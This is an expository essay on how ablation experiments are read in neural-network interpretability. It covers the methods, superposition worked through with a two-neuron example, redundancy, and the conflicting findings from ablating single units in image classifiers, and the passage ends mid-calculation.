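# What Selective Loss After Ablation Shows About Function in Neural Networks

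## What ablation shows and what is inferred from it

Ablation means disabling part of a trained neural network to see which of its abilities fail. The experimenter overwrites the numbers that the part produces and lets the rest of the network run as before. The reasoning resembles that used in studies of brain damage, and the method is now standard in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The effect of an ablation is simple to measure but harder to interpret, especially when one ability collapses and others survive, because that pattern looks like the discovery of a part with its own function.

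Face recognition is a typical example. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained one image classifier both to identify 1,714 people from their faces and to sort pictures of objects into 423 categories. In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) identified the 20% of filters (small pattern detectors) in that network's last convolutional layer whose removal hurt face recognition most. Turning off those filters reduced face recognition accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%.

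Miao and Dobs retrained the damaged network with the face filters permanently off, and its face accuracy recovered fully. They conclude that the filters are not strictly necessary. The loss after ablation is therefore not enough to conclude that the network contains a separate system for faces, made up of these filters. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the neuroscientists behind the original network, reasons similarly about the brain in *An optimized solution for face recognition*, an interview with Michalowski (2022). She argues that the brain has a separate face system because that is what an optimised solution looks like.

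Both conclusions go further than the results support. Retraining changes the network, so its recovery shows that this architecture can learn to recognise faces without those filters, but not what the filters did before. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) lists this among the known pitfalls of ablation, since testing a network straight after removing a part and retraining it without that part can lead to opposite conclusions. As for the separate system, some fall in accuracy was almost certain because Miao and Dobs chose the filters by how much removing them impaired face recognition. Accuracy was still 30.45% after the removal, while guessing among 1,714 people would be right less than 0.1% of the time. A good deal of face recognition therefore survived without the supposed separate system.

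### Units, heads and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For each input, every neuron in a layer computes one number, its activation. Typically, the neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes it through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, each filter slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. "Unit" can mean either a single neuron or a feature map.

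Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have attention heads as well as neurons. Attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe a well-studied kind that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it.

The activations of *n* units form a vector **h** in an *n*-dimensional activation space, with one axis for each unit. Any weighted combination of units defines a direction in this space, which can be represented by a vector **w** of length 1. The dot product **w**·**h** measures how strongly that direction is present in the current activations. Several directions span a subspace.

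A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a bed". This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three candidate definitions without committing to any. They argue that networks mostly represent features as directions, and they explain why single units might be special among directions. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to line features up with units. Where no such function is applied, as in the running vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next set of weights. The axes would be different, but the network would compute the same thing, so the choice to remove any one axis is nearly arbitrary.

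### Overwriting an activation

Write $h_i(x)$ for the activation of unit *i* on input *x*. The common ablations differ only in what they put in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give general definitions, which for a single unit come to this:

| Method | Value that replaces $h_i(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[h_i(x')]$, the average over a dataset *D* |
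| Resample ablation | $h_i(x')$, with $x'$ drawn from *D* independently of *x* |
| Counterfactual replacement | $h_i(\tilde{x})$, with $\tilde{x}$ matched to *x* but having a different correct answer |

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove all of the unit's information about the current input. Counterfactual replacement supplies wrong information, which is why *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "actively misleading". Li and Janson describe a milder version in which the matched input is neutral.

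To ablate a direction, one subtracts from **h** its component along **w**:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}$$

Since **w** has length 1, **w**·**h**′ = **w**·**h** − **w**·**h** = 0, and the part of **h** perpendicular to **w** is unchanged. If **w** is the axis of a single unit, the formula reduces to zero ablation of that unit. But one direction may not hold all the information about a property. Millière and Buckner describe iterative nullspace projection, which addresses this by training a linear classifier to read the property off the activations, projecting out what the classifier uses, training a new classifier on what remains, and repeating the process.

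All these methods can give later layers an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no normal input would produce and that training did not prepare them to handle. For example, suppose two ReLU units have activations **h** = (3, 1), and we remove the component along **w** = (0.6, 0.8). Since **w**·**h** = 2.6, the result is **h**′ = **h** − 2.6**w** = (1.44, −1.08), but a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number. Li and Janson split the harm of an ablation into deletion, the loss of information the network was using, and spoofing, the insertion of a value that makes later layers treat the input as a different one or respond incoherently. Only deletion is evidence of what the ablated part contributed, and the proportion of deletion to spoofing depends on the replacement value.

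Causal importance is the change in performance that an ablation brings about. For a network *M*, a component *A* and an average error $\mathcal{P}$ on some task,

$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(M^{\setminus A}) - \mathcal{P}(M),$$

where $M^{\setminus A}$ is the network with *A* ablated. Selectivity is a separate quantity: how much more strongly a unit responds to one class or property than to others, which researchers often condense into a class selectivity index. Selectivity comes from watching activations, causal importance from overwriting them, and a unit can have plenty of one and little of the other.

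### One task lost, another spared

Neuropsychologists developed the logic of selective loss by studying brain-damaged patients, and Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* is its classic statement. A patient who can no longer recognise objects but still recognises faces shows a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. This may only mean that objects are harder to recognise, so any damage would affect them first. If a second patient can recognise objects but not faces, the two cases form a double dissociation, which a simple difference in difficulty cannot explain. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) calls double dissociation the "gold standard" for modularity in neuroscience and applies the same test to artificial networks, using two ablations in place of two patients.

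The pattern is easy to produce in a network, perhaps too easy. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. They zeroed the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that mattered most for the class "ski resort". Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5% (chance is 50%), while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Zeroing the other 492 units had the reverse effect, leaving ski-resort accuracy at 77.7% but cutting accuracy over all classes to 2.1%.

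Formally, that is a double dissociation. But the four units most important for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other scenes, and Bau and colleagues found that each unit matters to a particular set of classes. The average loss doesn't show which other classes were damaged. If the classes are equally common in the test images, an average loss of 0.7 points over 365 classes could include losses of 50 points in each of five classes. A finding that other classes were spared therefore applies only to the tasks and level of averaging the experimenter chose.

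### Units and features do not line up

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Ablating it can damage all of them at once, so two tasks may fail together only because they share a unit.

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. An active feature therefore looks like faint activity in others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs, because they are then rarely active together. In one of their toy networks with two dimensions, the directions for five features, each absent 90% of the time, formed a pentagon.

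Millière and Buckner run the two notions together, but polysemanticity does not entail superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and represents just two features, with strengths *a* and *b*, and suppose training happened to leave the axes at an angle:

$$u_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two features lie along orthogonal directions in a two-dimensional space, so a rotation recovers them exactly, as $a = (u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (u_1-u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Zeroing either unit corrupts both features, while projecting out the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ removes *a* and leaves *b* unchanged. An experimenter who ablated only units would find no dissociation and might wrongly report that the network could not separate the two. Under superposition, no rotation gives every feature its own axis. Superposition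 does imply polysemanticity, because if there are more features than units and every feature affects at least one unit, some unit must carry two.

Single ablations also look harmless when information is distributed or redundant. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units carries the feature, so performance tends to decline gradually as units are removed. With redundancy, several components can each supply all of the same information. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial system of 24 components, designed to include three redundant pairs. Removing one member of a pair had little effect, but removing both abolished the function. A researcher testing components one at a time would have ranked all six among the least important. Later components can also partly offset an ablation by changing their output in the same forward pass,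 an effect known as self-repair.

### Four claims of rising strength

"These units recognise faces" can mean at least four things:

1. Effect: the component made a difference to performance under this particular intervention.
2. Selectivity of the effect: among the tasks tested, some suffered and others did not.
3. Role: the component performs a particular operation, one that somebody can state.
4. Separability: the network contains a separable function located there, a computation whose supporting parts one could remove without harming other computations.

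An ablation measures effect and selectivity more or less directly, but always relative to a replacement value and a list of tasks. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) deliberately limits its claims to these measurements, treating the damage from its ablations as a "controlled stress test" of the model rather than as evidence of the component's normal function.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is what it does. The same effect can fit several accounts of that role, so inferring the role from the effect takes an extra argument.

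Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, injected a silencing drug into a small brain area called Nif in five adult zebra finches. The birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babble of juveniles. In five other birds the team permanently destroyed Nif, and when these birds resumed singing two days later, their songs were much as before. They had not practised in between, so relearning cannot explain the recovery. Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of the song. Recordings after Nif lesions showed that HVC's activity was disturbed at first and returned to its old pattern over the following days, in step with the song. So the sudden loss of input had disrupted HVC, which then readjusted. This means song did not depend on Nif in the way the large effect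 of silencing it had suggested.

Every ablation of a network with fixed weights is of the sudden kind, because the network cannot recover as the finches did over those two days. Any disturbance downstream is therefore permanently attributed to the missing part. *Beyond receptive fields* reports a comparable error in networks that rescale their activations by statistics pooled along the whole sequence. Removing a component from these networks also removes a path that other components share, and the loss measured by ablation differs from the loss after retraining by roughly a factor of ten. Retraining is also not equivalent to the finches' recovery, because the birds regained their song without practice, whereas Miao and Dobs's network was trained again on faces.

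Hu and colleagues treat the finches and self-repair in attention heads as two cases where the measured effect combines the part's own contribution with the response of everything around it. Off-target disturbance makes a part look more important than it is, while self-repair makes it look less important. No general correction will fix both errors, and researchers cannot tell from the size of an effect which one is present.

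They propose stating the supposed operation first, then using it to predict where the effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same. For the face filters, the fall to 30.45% is consistent with two possible hypotheses. One is that the filters distinguish individuals, in which case removing them should make the network confuse similar-looking people but still distinguish a face from a chair. The other is that later layers merely rely on the filters for a certain overall level of input, in which case holding each filter at its average value should restore most of the lost accuracy.

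Showing that two functions are separable takes still more evidence, and double dissociation, the usual evidence for it, does not guarantee it. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* cites a 1993 study in which David Plaut and Shallice himself showed that graded damage to a small network can produce a double dissociation without separate modules. In the face network, face recognition could be only partly separate anyway. By Michalowski's account, faces and objects share the same general machinery in the early layers and are processed separately only in the later ones, so any separate face processing still depends on layers that object recognition also needs.

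## Three features in two neurons, worked by hand

With only two neurons, we can work out by hand what each contributes and compare that with what an ablation seems to show. The network below is a simplified version of the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained. It compresses three numbers into two, then estimates the original three from those two.

Let **x** = (x₁, x₂, x₃) hold the strengths of three features, none of them negative. A matrix *W* with two rows and three columns produces the activations of the two neurons, **h** = *W***x**, and the same matrix reads the features out again:

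$$\mathbf{y} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top \mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\,\mathbf{x})$$

The two neurons have no ReLU of their own, so their activations can be negative. Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*. All three directions have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf{w}_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

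Any two of these directions have dot product cos 120° = −½. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readouts before the ReLU are 1, −½ and −½. After the ReLU, the output is (1, 0, 0), which equals the input. By symmetry, the network also recovers feature 2 alone and feature 3 alone.

The arrangement does worse when features coincide. If two are present, each comes out at half strength. If all three are present and equally strong, their directions cancel and **h** = (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The arrangement is useful only because the features are sparse.

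### Two ablations and a rotation

Setting neuron 1 to zero reduces feature 1's output from 1 to 0, because feature 1 lies entirely along that neuron. When only feature 2 is active, **h** = (0, √3/2), and its readout is (√3/2)² = 0.75. Feature 3's readout is also 0.75, and neither feature activates the other's output.

If we set neuron 2 to zero instead, feature 1's output is still 1. But features 2 and 3 now both give **h** = (−½, 0), so both produce the output (0, 0.25, 0.25), and nothing downstream could distinguish them.

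This is a double dissociation. Without neuron 1, the network can't detect feature 1 but easily tells feature 2 from feature 3, while without neuron 2 it detects feature 1 perfectly but can't tell 2 from 3 at all. Mean ablation gives the same result as setting a neuron to zero if the three features are equally common and equally strong, because each neuron's average activation is then zero. Yet no feature has a dimension to itself. Each feature's direction overlaps with both of the others, and neuron 1 carries a quarter of each of features 2 and 3 as well as all of feature 1.

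The next step is to turn all three directions by 45 degrees, to 45, 165 and 285. If *O* is the rotation matrix, the new weights are *OW*, and since a rotation satisfies $O^\top O = I$,

$$(OW)^\top (OW) = W^\top O^\top O\, W = W^\top W$$

The output depends only on this product, so the rotated network computes the same function for every possible input. The ablations give quite different results:

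| Directions | Ablated | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 120°, 240° | neuron 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0°, 120°, 240° | neuron 2 | 1 | 0.25 (same output as feature 3) | 0.25 (same output as feature 2) |
| 45°, 165°, 285° | neuron 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 45°, 165°, 285° | neuron 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

In the rotated network, ablating neuron 1 destroys feature 2 and spares feature 3, while ablating neuron 2 does the reverse. What remains of feature 2 after neuron 1 is ablated is misleading, because the output for feature 1 (0.18) is larger than the output for feature 2 (0.07). A researcher with the original network would report that neuron 1 is for feature 1, and a colleague with the rotated copy would report that it is for feature 2. Both would have a clean double dissociation as evidence, even though the two networks behave identically.

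When feature *j* is present alone, **h** = **w**ⱼ. Zeroing neuron *k* removes one coordinate of **h**, so the readout for *j* becomes the sum of the squares of the remaining coordinates, which is 1 − w²ⱼₖ. All the numbers in the table follow from this formula. The pattern of loss therefore depends on how the features lie relative to the neurons, which the network's behaviour does not determine. The three features' losses add up to 1.5 in every row, so rotating the network only changes how the loss is divided among them.

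The pattern also depends on which inputs the experimenter tests. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the intact network outputs 0.5 for each. Zeroing neuron 1 in the original arrangement raises the output for feature 2 to 0.75, because it removes the interference from feature 1. The same ablation lowers the output for feature 2 when that feature appears alone.

This freedom to rotate exists only because the two neurons have no ReLU, but double dissociations can occur without it. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on every hidden neuron, and at moderate sparsity two of the neurons in one network carried three features in a kind of binary code. In idealised form, feature A switches on both neurons, B only neuron 1 and C only neuron 2. Zeroing neuron 1 deletes B but leaves inputs containing only C unchanged, while zeroing neuron 2 deletes C but leaves inputs containing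 only B unchanged. From tests on B and C alone, each feature would seem to have its own neuron. Only a test on A would reveal the shared code, because A becomes indistinguishable from C when neuron 1 is zeroed and from B when neuron 2 is zeroed.

### Removing a direction

An experimenter who knows the feature directions can project out feature *i* instead of zeroing a neuron. With feature *j* present alone, the activations become

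$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{w}_j - (\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

and taking the dot product with **w**ⱼ gives what remains of feature *j*:

$$\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}' = 1 - (\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2$$

Feature *i* drops to 0, and in the triangle every other feature keeps 1 − ¼ = 0.75. The formula depends only on the angles between features, so rotation doesn't change the result. This is an advantage over ablating neurons, and it is also why searching for the right rotation can reveal separable subspaces that ablating single neurons would miss. But the features still overlap after any rotation, so removing one still weakens the others.

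This loss is much harder to detect in a larger space. Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The squared dot product of two random directions averages 1/1,000, so projecting out one feature removes about 0.1% of the strength of each of the others. Even the most affected feature should lose only about 1.5%. No practical set of tests would detect such small losses, and the experimenter would report a perfectly selective ablation. Yet the losses add up to about 10 features' worth, ten times what the ablation was meant to remove.

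A cleverer arrangement would hardly help. For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d\,(d-m)}{m}$$

Dividing by *d* gives the collateral loss from removing one feature, averaged over the choice of feature, which here is at least 9. Such a loss may not matter, since later layers may well make no errors when everything is weakened by 0.1%.

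Trained toy models often distribute the loss in the opposite way. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 400 features in 30 dimensions, and over a wide range of sparsity the features formed antipodal pairs, with each feature pointing exactly opposite to its partner. Partners have a dot product of −1, so projecting out one leaves 1 − (−1)² = 0 of the other, while features outside the pair lose nothing. In smaller models, partners tended to be features that never occur together. An ablation aimed at one feature could therefore also remove its partner, and the experimenter could miss this because the partner is absent from every input used to check the target.

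Projection causes part of this damage because it removes the component along **w**ᵢ whether it is positive or negative, although the ReLU readout responds only to positive values. Subtracting the component only when it is positive would delete feature *i* and leave its antipodal partner intact. In the triangle, it would also leave features 2 and 3 at full strength when they appear alone. In other arrangements, features that overlap positively with **w**ᵢ would still be weakened.

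### When either neuron is enough

So far, ablation has made the features look more separate than they are. When neurons are redundant, ablating them one at a time can miss a function altogether. Suppose two neurons have activations *a* and *b*, which both equal 1 when some feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the readout is min(1, *a* + *b*). When the feature is present, the intact network outputs min(1, 2) = 1. It still outputs 1 if only one neuron is set to zero, but outputs 0 if both are. Some attention heads in language models back each other up in a similar way.

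The way to detect this is to remove both and compare. If *c*(*i*) is the damage from removing component *i*, *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* defines the interaction of two components as

$$J_{ij} = c(i,j) - c(i) - c(j)$$

For the redundant pair, *J* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the readout is instead max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), it needs both neurons. Ablating either one then reduces the output to zero, ablating both has no further effect, and *J* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

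The paper tests how much of such a structure one can recover in its 24-component systems, where three of the 276 possible pairs are redundant. Adding up the effects of single lesions predicted most joint lesions very well, with an average error of 0.004, because most pairs do not interact. The error was 0.054 on pairs held back because they did interact. Single lesions were worthless for finding the redundant pairs. Their average precision, a score that reaches 1 when all the true pairs are at the top of the ranking, was 0.011, the same as the fraction of pairs that are redundant (3/276). A model fitted to single lesions, 56 pair lesions and eight substitutions of one component for another scored 0.541 on redundant pairs, but only 0.016 on complementary pairs, where both members are needed. Joint lesions therefore help much with redundancy, but a limited sample of them does not reveal every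 kind of interaction.

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets. One way to summarise them is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly. Let *v*(*S*) be the network's performance when only the components in *S* are intact. One adds the components in some order, notes how much performance changes when component *i* arrives, and averages over all orders *R*. In the notation of *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*,

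$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

where *Sᵢ*(*R*) contains the components that come before *i*. In practice researchers sample the orders. For the redundant pair, whichever neuron arrives first raises performance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. That is a better answer than the zero from single ablations. But the pair that needs both neurons also gets ½ each, so Shapley values alone cannot distinguish spare parts from parts that only work together, and one still needs a pairwise term like *J*.

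*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared the two approaches on a network of 19 neurons that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 made almost no difference. But cutting one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron to itself, did more damage than silencing the whole neuron, and more than cutting any other connection.

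This happens because neuron 0 selects "no action". One input neuron excites it, and its self-loop inhibits it. Without the loop, it becomes overactive and the player freezes. Cutting the excitatory connection as well restores normal play, and silencing the whole neuron is harmless because it removes the excitation and the loop together. When a second lesion restores function lost to an earlier one, neuroscientists call it the Sprague effect.

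Shapley values, estimated from 1,000 random orders, ranked neuron 0 as the most important. They attributed its importance to the self-loop and gave the excitatory connection a negative value. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that lesioning one element at a time gives a biased picture, and they extend the criticism to double dissociation, which also removes one element at a time.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's case against single lesions is convincing, but it is less clear that their Shapley ranking is the correct one. The network plays just as well with only neuron 0 removed. The ranking puts that neuron first because it measures average contribution across damaged versions of the network, which is different from how much the intact network depends on the neuron. In a typical term of that average, about half of the other components are already missing, so off-distribution activations are a greater worry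 than with a single ablation. Fakhar and Hilgetag themselves say that the Shapley value does not reveal the mechanism, which they found by looking at the activity of the neurons and connections the ranking had identified.

### How far this carries to real networks

The triangle proves that a double dissociation between neurons can arise even when no feature has its own dimension. One example is enough to prove this, so no finding about large networks could overturn it. How often trained networks resemble the triangle is an empirical question. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition, and the mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure that the neat geometry will.

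Shi and colleagues also caution that random starting weights can make a neuron polysemantic, by favouring it for two features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from this and how much from superposition.

Experiments on small trained networks confirm that the computation itself can be shared, at least under some training objectives. In one study that Shi and colleagues review, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. When the objective penalised large errors heavily, each feature was spread across five to seven neurons and each neuron carried 10 to 12 features. Zeroing one neuron in such a network should weaken about a tenth of the features and leave the rest almost untouched. This loss would be selective, but the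 affected features need not have anything in common besides that neuron.

The evidence for language models is more indirect. In one experiment described in the survey, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron increased the model's loss, its error in predicting text, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Redundancy in the larger model would explain the difference, but so would a code spread over more neurons, or a neuron that detects French without contributing much to the prediction. A single ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a sum of three neurons' activations could pick out a particular compound word almost perfectly, though each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. They read this as superposition, but they did not show that the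 layer holds more features than neurons.

The collateral-loss formula also assumes that each feature is a single known direction, but some features may not be. Shi and colleagues cite language models in which the days of the week lie around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, so removing any one direction would remove only part of the information.

Even when features are single directions, researchers have to estimate them. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a large set of candidate directions, with only a few active at a time. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a candidate that seemed to represent "starts with S" but was inactive on the word "short". A different candidate, specific to "short", carried the information about its first letter. Ablating that candidate sharply reduced the model's preference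 for the correct letter, while ablating any other had little effect. Someone who ablated only the "starts with S" direction would have found the spelling of "short" intact, and might have concluded that the model could spell the word without representing its first letter.

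## Removing single units from image classifiers

In the two-neuron network, the weights show how much of each feature a neuron represents. An image classifier has thousands of units, and its weights can't be read this way, so researchers usually infer a unit's function from the images that activate it most strongly. For example, they call a unit activated most strongly by pictures of beds a "bed unit".

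Two groups tested this kind of inference in 2018 by removing units one at a time, and their conclusions seemed to conflict. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that a unit's preference for one class is a poor predictor of how much the network's performance depends on it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing one unit that responds to beds can lower a network's accuracy on a class by almost 25 percentage points.

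### The class selectivity index

Both groups measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience. For each class, one averages the unit's activation over all test images of that class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{rest}$ is the unit's mean activation across all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

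A ReLU unit's activations are never negative, so its index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). A unit that averages 4 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has an index of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

The index is a ratio of averages, so quite different units can have the same value. A unit with averages of 0.04 and 0.01 also gets 0.6, although its output is a hundred times weaker. The index also depends on the number of classes. Suppose a unit responds equally to five classes and never to any other. With ten classes, $\mu_{rest}$ is 4/9 of $\mu_{max}$ and the index is 0.38, but with 365 classes, $\mu_{rest}$ is only 4/364 of $\mu_{max}$ and the index is 0.98. So in a network with hundreds of classes, a unit can have an index close to 1 even if it responds equally to several of them.

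Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit carrying a little information about every class would have a low index. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which counts information about several classes, and got similar results.

Averages also hide how much a unit's response varies within a class. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined a unit in the image classifier AlexNet that had an index of 0.92 for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs. Yet the unit stayed at zero for 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images. When the threshold was set to best separate Monarchs from other images, over 99% of the images above it showed something else.

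The last figure is not as bad as it sounds, because the test included about 720,000 other images. A unit that responded wrongly to 5% of them would produce 36,000 false alarms against at most 1,241 hits. Even so, this unit would be a very poor butterfly detector on its own, and its index does not show this.

### Selective units that hardly matter

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They clamped one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose. On CIFAR-10, they had also tried clamping feature maps to their average activation, which did more damage than clamping them to zero.

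They then ranked the units by selectivity and by importance and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

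In these networks, selectivity rose with depth, while ablations did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Ranking the units of all layers together would therefore produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance even if the two were unrelated within every layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers. In the later layers, where researchers usually look for units that detect objects, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

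Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may be harmful, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading. The ablations support the second suggestion better than the first. Removing a harmful unit would improve the network, but a low or negative correlation between selectivity and importance shows only that selective units matter less than others. Their other argument for harm is that batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, improves networks and lowers selectivity. But batch normalization has many other effects, so only training a network directly for or against selectivity could isolate its effect.

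They also note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features, which turned out to be an important limit. In a network that classifies scenes, for example, "bed" can be a feature but is not a class.

### A large loss in one class out of 365

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, then removed units by setting their weights and biases to zero. One unit in conv5, the last convolutional layer, responded most strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, about as small a drop as the work of Morcos and colleagues would suggest. But accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15.

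The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. But in the three convolutional layers plotted, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

These figures are compatible because, as in the ski-resort example, an average over 365 classes can hide large losses in a few of them. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15)/365 ≈ 0.1 points to the overall loss, or about half of it. With 200 test images per class, the network recognised 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms, out of 73,000 images. The more classes there are, the less a loss in one of them shows:

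| Dataset | Classes | Overall loss when one class loses 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 points |
| Places | 365 | 0.14 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.05 points |

Averaging across classes can also reverse the order of importance. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy by 50 points in one class and has no effect on the other 364, while removing unit B lowers accuracy by half a point in every class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points without A and 0.5 points without B, so B looks more than three times as important. By largest class loss, A is a hundred times as important. Zhou and colleagues found this reversal in their data. Removing units with higher class selectivity tended to lower overall accuracy less, as in the earlier study, but lowered accuracy more in the most affected class.

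Both papers can be right. Averaging over classes can hide specialised damage in the ImageNet network, but it does not explain everything in the first paper, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes. If removing a selective unit had wiped out recognition of one digit, overall accuracy would have dropped by roughly 10 points, and the loss could hardly have stayed level. The many selective units whose removal had almost no effect on MNIST were therefore not essential for recognising any digit.

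Redundancy is one possible reason, since each hidden layer of that network had 128 units. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a much smaller network on the same digits, with 20 units in the first hidden layer and 10 in the second, and found that single units mattered a great deal. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points overall and by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another damaged mainly the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. So the unit with the clearest specialty was far from the most important, even though the network had ten classes to distinguish and little spare capacity.

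Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs, and the damage was greater than the summed damage from removing each unit alone. In terms of the interaction *J*, the pairs were partly redundant.

The two 2018 papers also studied differently trained networks. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, while Zhou and colleagues' basic AlexNet did not have it. When Zhou and colleagues added it, the largest class losses shrank. The losses shrank much further when they trained the network with dropout on conv5, which switches off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. That network was only 2% less accurate, but its class information was spread across many units. How much a network relies on single units therefore depends partly on its training, not just on the task.

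### How much of the largest loss is chance

A claim about the worst-hit class has a statistical weakness. Among hundreds of classes, some will do worse after any change to the network, and picking the one with the largest drop tends to favor classes where chance added to the drop.

To see the size of the bias, imagine removing a unit that has no systematic effect on any class. In each class, 5% of images change from right to wrong and, on average, another 5% change from wrong to right. Each image then adds −1, 0 or +1 to the number of correct answers, with a variance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. For 200 images, the standard deviation of the net change is

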